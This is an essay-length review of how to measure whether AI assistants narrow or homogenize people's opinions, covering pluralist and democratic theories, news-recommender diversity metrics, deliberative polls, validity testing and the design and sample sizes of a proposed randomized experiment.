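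Kirsten and colleagues connect Longino's work with a pluralist tradition, which holds that inquiry often advances when several models or methods coexist. They add that people understand an explanation better when they can compare it with alternatives. But they don't think a model should always give as many answers as possible, because people often need a standard answer.

The main reply is that criticism is what improves inquiry, and a variety of views only makes criticism more likely. Longino's own conditions for good inquiry include places where people can criticise each other, a willingness to respond, shared standards and equality of intellectual authority. A diversity score measures none of these. A town split into two equal camps has an effective number of 2 whether the camps argue every week or never speak.

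Successful criticism may also reduce the number of views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Karl Popper thought the purpose of criticism was to eliminate false theories, whereas John Stuart Mill thought it was to improve them. If Popper was right, a falling diversity score could be a sign that inquiry is going well.

### Agreement as the proper result of evidence

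The opposite view is that people who share good evidence ought to end up agreeing. If a town stays evenly split over whether antibiotics work after years of clear trials, half the town either hasn't seen the evidence or is ignoring it. An assistant that preserved this split for the sake of diversity would keep people mistaken about their own health.

This is a strong argument for settled facts, but agreement is a much better sign of truth when people reach it independently. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and yes and no are equally likely to be right. If they work separately and all agree, the chance that they are right is

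0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If all three copied an assistant that is right 70% of the time, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the assistant's answer, and the chance that they are right is still 0.70. The effective number of views is 1 in both cases. A book in a Cambridge series on the philosophy of science, also called *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, has a section on when we can tell that a scientific consensus amounts to shared knowledge. We would have to ask the same question about agreement in a population that consults one assistant.

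### What democracy requires

The democratic argument for diversity is that people can't take part in public debate on equal terms if it leaves out their interests. Laws on rent, for example, affect landlords, tenants and people who are still looking for a home, so the debate needs to include the interests of all three. This argument doesn't depend on disagreement leading to the truth. The reply is that democracy also needs people to have something in common, because they can't debate an event that half of them have never heard of.

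How much of each it needs depends on the theory of democracy. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, apply four theories to news recommenders:

- Liberal theory puts individual freedom first. Someone may read only celebrity news if that is what she wants.
- Participatory theory expects citizens to follow public affairs. They should see the same topics, with opinions represented roughly in proportion to their support.
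- Deliberative theory wants people to weigh opposing views calmly, so each view gets equal space.
- Critical theory gives extra space to marginalised people and to emotional or provocative writing.

The researchers don't rank the theories, and leave each news organisation to choose one. They also propose five metrics, which Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, put on a common scale. Each metric compares a distribution *Q*, which describes the recommendations, with another distribution, *P*:

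divergence = √(*H*(*M*) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2)

where *H* is entropy in bits and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Articles further down the list count for less, so the second gets half the weight of the first and the third gets a third.

| Metric | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
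|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics recommended to a user and topics in her reading history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Reading difficulty of the same two sets | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events recommended to one user and to another | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in recommended and available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
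| Representation | Viewpoints in recommended and available articles | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | Balance of minority and majority people in recommended and available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

Fragmentation is a form of between-person diversity, and the theories imply opposite goals for it. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) notes that a more homogeneous public sphere is an explicit goal of participatory theory. A news site that made its readers more alike could therefore do well by participatory standards and badly by liberal ones.

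Representation is the most complicated of the five. Suppose 70% of the available articles oppose rent caps and 30% support them. The table shows how far each of four possible feeds diverges from each of three targets, ignoring the order of the articles.

| Feed (against : for) | From the available articles (70:30) | From an equal split (50:50) | From the inverse (30:70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
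| 50:50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 30:70 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 100:0 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The feed that contains only objections diverges more from the available articles than the feed that favours the minority view, so an editor who followed critical theory and looked for a high score could easily choose the wrong one. The 2020 paper avoids this by changing the target to suit the theory, so that 0 is always the best score. The choice of target is then the only value judgement, and anyone can see what it is.

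Some of the measurements behind the metrics are crude. In their test on articles from MSN News, Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted people as minority voices if they had no Wikipedia page. This would include an obscure landlord but exclude a famous campaigner for a minority. Random recommendations diverged most on every metric, as they do on ordinary diversity scores, and the researchers rightly don't conclude that recommendations should be random.

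The available articles may be unbalanced too. *D-RDW* (2025) used a collection of Danish news that mentioned some political parties more than others, so it aimed for a large divergence from that collection. If the collection had been balanced, the same divergence could have been a fault.

An assistant has no fixed collection of articles, so someone would have to take *P* from an opinion poll, a panel of experts or a set of search results. None of the five metrics measures whether a viewpoint is true. Giving each viewpoint equal space would be a reasonable target on whether tenants or newcomers should come first, but misleading on whether antibiotics cure colds.

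### Deliberative polls as a standard

Hewitt and colleagues base their standard on a process instead of a mix of viewpoints. People who disagree about rent caps might still agree that a deliberative poll, with its balanced briefings, is a fair way to change minds. If an assistant shifts average opinion in the same direction as such a poll did, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable. A shift in the opposite direction is a reason to investigate the cause.

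The argument is that these polls reduce three common worries about persuasion. Participants meet people from the other side, which limits political bias. They learn facts they would otherwise have missed, so their new opinions are better informed. They mostly change their minds for reasons they accept, so the process respects their autonomy.

By this standard, some loss of diversity is acceptable, because opinions became less spread out in the deliberative polls. The AI conversations shifted opinions in the same direction as the polls but did not reproduce this convergence, and it isn't obvious whether direction or convergence matters more. Earlier research found that deliberative polls could reduce polarization on complex policies, rather than on symbolic questions of identity, so we shouldn't expect even good deliberation to bring opinions closer on every issue.

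The standard has other limits. Experts still have to choose what goes into the briefings, and the idea comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. An assistant might do better than a poll by supplying a fact the briefings lacked, and it would be wrong to penalise it for that. The researchers also don't want developers to train models to match the polls, because an assistant could produce the same shift in opinion by different means. This approach needs a recent poll on the same question, whereas RADio can score any set of articles with the right labels.

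### Letting people specify what matters

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that AI safety research should treat homogenization as a central problem, but that diversity has meaning only in a specified context. The people concerned choose the features they care about, and each output gets a score from 0 to 1 on each feature. The average scores describe the model's default, and an output's distance from them measures how unusual it is.

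As a demonstration, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 201 short love stories about a nurse. The average score was 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse and 0.99 for a different-sex couple. When the story had to begin with a nurse and "his partner", the score for a same-sex couple rose from 0 to 0.20. The model apparently associated male nurses with same-sex relationships, which a test without that opening would not have shown.

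Under the framework, not every loss of variety is harmful. In the antibiotics example, the town could choose truth as a feature and welcome convergence on it. If the feature is toxicity, developers want every output to score 0. Rios-Sialer describes this kind of homogenization as characteristic of alignment, the training that makes models behave as intended. The same training may also remove variety that people wanted to keep.

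One of the paper's measures turns the average scores into shares and calculates an effective number of features. This can overstate diversity because one story can score 1 on two features, such as a female nurse and a different-sex couple. A model that wrote that same story every time would have an effective number of 2 instead of 1. Deciding who chooses the features is a harder problem. Rios-Sialer wants the affected communities to take part, but acknowledges that some minorities prefer not to be visible.

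### Could sameness help ideas travel?

Ghafouri (2025) argues in *The Variance Paradox* that some homogenization could eventually produce more new ideas. Specialists often can't use each other's work because they don't share a vocabulary. If AI describes everything in the same plain style, outsiders can understand it and combine ideas from different fields. For example, a team working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that one of its compounds shares a part with a cancer drug, because AI tools describe both molecules the same way.

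Ghafouri predicts a U-shaped curve, in which novelty falls as AI spreads and later recovers as people combine the standardised ideas. The recovery depends on people selecting and questioning what the AI gives them. If they just accept it, novelty keeps falling. Too much convergence would also eliminate the ideas people need to combine.

This is a reasonable argument about wording. In Burtch's study, programmers' wording became more alike, but there was no clear evidence that their approaches did. The argument is weaker for beliefs, because a shared vocabulary is useful only if people still have different things to say. Ghafouri offers a framework but has not tested it. A steady decline in diversity with no recovery would refute it, but the delay before recovery depends on the field, so a supporter could explain away many years of decline.

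### Choosing a baseline

Whether an assistant reduces diversity also depends on the alternative it is compared with. The invented figures below are effective numbers of arguments about rent caps, and they show how the same assistant could be judged in three different ways.

| Source of arguments | Individual | Between-person | The assistant's users, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 3 | 1.3 | – |
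| Web search | 2 | 1.2 | See more and are slightly less alike |
| Conversation with friends | 1.5 | 2.5 | See more and are more alike |
| Organised deliberation | 4 | 1 | See less and are less alike |

The right baseline depends on the purpose. To find out what assistants have changed, researchers should compare them with what people would otherwise have used, often a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whom Hewitt and colleagues cite, report that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. A more demanding standard, such as deliberation, makes sense for judging whether assistants are good enough, though few people would spend a weekend deliberating if they had no assistant.

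The period before AI is the hardest baseline to use. Ghafouri suggests measuring variety before and after AI spread through a field, but other things will have changed over the same years, and the result could depend on which part of the U-shaped curve the measurements covered. The earlier period also had its own distortions, such as search rankings and personalised feeds. If the town was evenly split over antibiotics because residents had read bad advice online, there is no reason to treat that split as the natural level of diversity.

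## How could a metric be shown to track changes in belief?

A diversity score for an assistant's answers is evidence about beliefs only if the two are linked. Social scientists have a standard procedure for testing such links, because much of what they study, such as social class or ideology, can't be measured directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapted it for computer scientists in *Measurement and Fairness*, and Hartmann and colleagues later proposed using it in research on echo chambers.

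Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted costs to measure need. But Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy, because costs also depend on access to care. The software could have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong patients. A count of the claims on someone's screen is a similar proxy for what she believes.

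### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI often go straight from a broad idea to a benchmark, which leaves it unclear what the benchmark measures. They recommend writing an explicit definition first. Tenants and landlords could then dispute a definition of "diverse answers about rent caps", which would be hard if it existed only as code.

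The effective number of claims shown to a user, for example, is meant to measure exposure diversity. That might be defined as the variety of distinct, accurate and relevant claims about rent caps that appear on one person's screen over eight weeks, weighted by how often each appears. Requiring accuracy prevents invented facts from raising the score, and counting only claims that appear on the person's screen excludes those the assistant could have made but didn't.

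The method that Wright and colleagues used to extract claims could supply the counts, with some changes. They tried three prompts for splitting text into claims and had a language model judge the results. The prompt they chose scored 4.69 out of 5 for quality but missed an average of 0.25 claims in every three sentences. Another scored 4.58 and missed only 0.06. Wright and colleagues preferred quality because they were going to discard some claims anyway to make their samples comparable. But in one person's thirty-sentence answer, their prompt would miss about 2.5 claims and the second prompt about 0.6, so the second would probably be better. This difference illustrates why Wallach and colleagues recommend testing an instrument again in each new context.

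### Testing the score

The score should also be repeatable. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. If the same transcript yielded nine claims one day and fifteen the next, there would be little point in running other tests on the metric.

Content validity is the degree to which a score captures the whole concept and nothing else. The effective number of claims doesn't reflect which side each claim supports, so if the definition requires both sides of the debate, researchers would also have to report the effective number of sides.

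To test convergent validity, researchers compare the score with another measure of the same thing that they already trust. They could ask people to read the transcripts and list the different arguments, since overall impressions of variety may not be reliable enough. In *More Is Not More* (2026), people judged the diversity of viewpoints in 42 matched sets of model responses without knowing how the responses had been produced. Their judgments matched exactly only 52.4% of the time, and their agreement was 0.298 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A metric can't closely match the judges' ratings when the judges disagree this much with each other.

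Discriminant validity means that the score isn't measuring something else, such as length. When the judges in *More Is Not More* preferred one response, it was the longer one 58.9% of the time. Some correlation with length is reasonable, because a longer answer has room for more claims. A stricter test would be to write the same four claims in 100, 300 and 900 words and check that the score stays about the same. It should also stay the same if someone rephrases every sentence, and it shouldn't rise if someone adds a false claim.

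Researchers could do all this in a few weeks with stored transcripts. Criterion validity, which Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity, is much harder to test because it requires data on what people believe.

### The missing study

The study would randomly assign people to assistants that differ in exposure diversity and as little else as possible. For each topic, researchers would compile twelve accurate claims, six on each side, and give people one of three assistants:

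| Assistant | What each person sees | Individual effective number | Between-person effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | All twelve claims | 12 | 1 |
| Narrow, shared | The same four claims as everyone else | 4 | 1 |
| Narrow, varied | Four claims drawn at random | 4 | 3 |

Each set of four would have two claims from each side, to keep the average stance balanced. All the answers would be equally long and equally confident in tone. The two narrow assistants would then differ only in whether everyone sees the same claims, so comparing them is the best test of homogenization. Comparing the broad assistant with the narrow, shared one tests narrowing less reliably, because each claim in a narrow answer gets three times as many words, and people may find a more detailed argument more persuasive. To check for this, a fourth group could get answers with four claims at a third of the length.

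The study would need many topics. With only one, the shared set of four claims might happen to be unusually persuasive.

The eight-week persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues is a useful template. They used their own chatbot, so they could log every conversation, and participants had four weeks of paid use to get used to it before the experiment began. They sorted participants into blocks of twenty people with similar opinions, habits and trust in the chatbot, and randomised within each block. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so there was no sign that one version had caused more people to drop out.

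Before and after the eight weeks, participants would rate each policy from 0 to 100, say how confident they were, and write down every argument they could think of. An open question is better than a checklist because a checklist would show people the arguments. Jiang and colleagues recorded opinions and confidence this way before and after a conversation. Asking people only whether they are for or against a policy would miss many changes in how strongly they hold their views. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, people kept their view but held it more strongly in 28.7% of cases, and held it less strongly without changing sides in another 9.0%.

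A final survey would follow some weeks later, even if the first results showed no effect. Velez and colleagues planned a four-week follow-up but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports tentative signs that arguing against one's own side has delayed benefits, though its sample was too small to establish this.

The main analysis should compare people by the assistant they were assigned, not by how many claims they saw, because curious people will ask more questions and see more claims. Researchers can adjust for how much the assignment changed exposure. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, assignment to the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations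 for the people whose exposure changed because of the assignment.

The narrow assistants would withhold relevant arguments, so researchers should tell participants in advance that this may happen and give them the full list after the last survey.

### How many people it would take

By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level. The true effect then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With *n* people in each of two groups, and roughly bell-shaped opinions, the standard errors are

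difference in averages, in standard deviations: √(2/*n*)

difference in the logarithms of the two standard deviations: √(1/*n*)

To detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the average, *n* must be 2 × (2.8/0.1)², or about 1,600. To detect a 5% fall in the standard deviation, which changes its natural logarithm by 0.051, *n* must be (2.8/0.051)², or about 3,000.

Changes in spread are hard to detect because plausible ones are small, not because spread is inherently harder to measure than an average. A 10% fall would need only about 700 people per group. If an assistant pulled everyone 5% of the way towards a position two standard deviations from the average, the average would move by 0.1 standard deviations, but the spread would fall by only 5%. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

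The number of people needed also depends on how opinions are distributed. If opinions are spread evenly across the scale, about 1,200 people per group would be enough to detect the 5% fall. If most people are in the middle and a few are at the extremes, it would take more than 3,000 per group, because those few have a large influence on the standard deviation.

Surveying people's opinions beforehand reduces the sample needed because much of the variation in their final answers was already there at the start. If *r* is the correlation between the two surveys, adjusting for the first one multiplies the sample needed for an average by 1 − *r*². For spread, the multiplier is 1 − *r*⁴, because the adjustment uses each person's squared distance from the average, and those squared distances have a correlation of only *r*². The table gives the number of people needed in each group.

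| Effect to detect | No earlier survey | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shifts by 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |
| Standard deviation falls by 10% | 700 | 540 | 300 |
| Standard deviation falls by 5% | 3,000 | 2,300 | 1,300 |

The last column is achievable. Velez and colleagues measured opinions on basic income six times before their experiment began, and their estimate had a standard error of 0.018. Without those earlier surveys, the standard error would have been about 0.04, so the surveys improved precision roughly as much as quadrupling the sample would have.

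Even a large study can have too few participants in each group once it divides them up. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 participants, but only about 340 per topic, of whom about 85 were in the comparison group. These small groups help explain why they couldn't tell whether AI conversations had widened the spread of opinion.

Recruitment could be the biggest obstacle. If 19% of people drop out, the study would have to start with about 11,100 to finish with three groups of 3,000. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million invitations to end up with 3,160 participants, and at that rate this study would need over 17 million invitations. Earlier surveys would cut that number by more than half, and a paid online panel would make recruitment much easier.

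### Results that would support or sink the metric

The between-person score would pass if opinions were clearly more spread out in the varied group than in the shared group. It would fail if the spread was the same even though the scores differed threefold. With 3,000 people per group, the margin of error would be about 3.6% either way, so a result close to zero would rule out a 5% difference. Researchers could also use larger pools of claims for some topics to test whether a bigger difference in the score goes with a bigger difference in the spread of opinions.

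If the individual score is valid, people who used the broad assistant should be able to name more arguments weeks later than people who used the narrow, shared one. If they can't, perhaps because most people remember two or three arguments however many they read, the score doesn't track learning, let alone changes in belief. The score should also predict beliefs better than a simple word count does, since otherwise there is no reason to extract claims.

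If the metric predicts which arguments people know but not what they conclude, researchers could use it to measure learning, but not to warn that opinions are converging.

Failing the test on spread alone would not prove that exposure has no effect. Different sets of claims would raise the standard deviation by 5% only if their effects varied between people by about 0.32 standard deviations, because √(1 + 0.32²) is about 1.05. The openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' study moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, and a balanced set of claims would presumably move them less.

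A more sensitive test would use only the varied group, where chance determines which claims each person sees. If people who saw the claim about repairs end up more opposed to rent caps than people who didn't, differences in exposure are creating differences in opinion. The test could detect this with fewer than 1,000 people, even if the claims explained only 2% of the variation in opinions. An effect that small would raise the standard deviation of opinions by about 1%, so the link would be real but matter little in practice.

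### People who talk to each other

Contact between participants could hide part of the effect, as in experiments on social networks, because someone with the narrow assistant may hear the missing arguments from a friend with the broad one.

Recruiting strangers largely avoids this, but it also leaves out an important effect. If everyone in a town used the same assistant and it presented a narrow range of arguments, they couldn't hear the missing ones from their friends.

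To include that effect, researchers could assign whole towns or workplaces to one assistant. They would need more participants, because neighbours tend to have similar opinions and so each adds less information. To estimate an average, they would need 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many, where *m* is the number of participants per town and ρ is the correlation between the opinions of two people from the same town. With 50 participants per town and a correlation of only 0.02, that is almost twice as many.

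### Topics that seldom come up

People rarely discuss politics with an assistant. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 American conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in September. About 5.75% concerned politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults were using chatbots to get election information, although about half use chatbots for some purpose.

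Conversations about any single issue are rarer still. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform, and abortion in 0.04%. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have about a 21% chance of discussing immigration at least once. If the assistant shifted the views of people who discussed it by 0.1 standard deviations, the average across everyone would shift by about 0.02. Detecting a shift that small without surveying people beforehand would take about 34,000 people per group.

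The practical solution is to pay people to ask about the chosen topics. Velez and colleagues did this in a side experiment on social media. A chatbot with a favourable slant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later. Assigned conversations measure the effect of discussing a topic, so researchers would have to combine the result with data on how often the topic comes up in ordinary use.

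Ballot measures and judicial elections might allow a more natural study. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in these lower-profile contests. Voters also hear less about these contests elsewhere, so the assistant's answer could be a large part of the information they see.

### When developers optimise the score

A score that predicts beliefs today may stop doing so once developers try to raise it. When American school districts used students' test results to judge teachers and decide whether to keep them, schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test, according to Jacobs and Wallach.

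Diversity scores are easy to raise in unhelpful ways. In recommender research, random suggestions score very high. The simplest way to raise a language model's score is to increase its temperature, but Rios-Sialer cites research showing that this adds more incoherence than novelty.

Requiring claims to be accurate and relevant would not fully prevent developers from raising the effective number with minor facts. Suppose an answer makes four important claims about rent caps, and the developer adds eight brief facts, such as the year in which a particular city introduced its cap. All eight are true and on topic, so the effective number rises from 4 to 12. The reader learns almost nothing more about whether caps are a good idea, and she may stop reading before the fourth important claim.

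Even an honest improvement in a test score may not carry over to real use. Velez and colleagues wanted their chatbot to bring up basic income equally often whether it was arguing for or against it. Their first instructions produced 8 mentions in 40 test conversations (20%) when it argued in favour and 2 in 40 (5%) when it argued against. After they used software to revise the instructions, the rates on new test messages were 30% and 23%. These short tests understated the imbalance in live use. People whose chatbot argued in favour averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, compared with 1.8 for the others.

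Auditors could make the score harder to game by keeping their questions and lists of important claims private, changing them regularly, and scoring real conversations as well as test prompts. They would also need to repeat a small version of the belief study every year or two with current assistants. If scores kept rising but people could not name more arguments than before, developers would probably be raising the score without improving what people learn.
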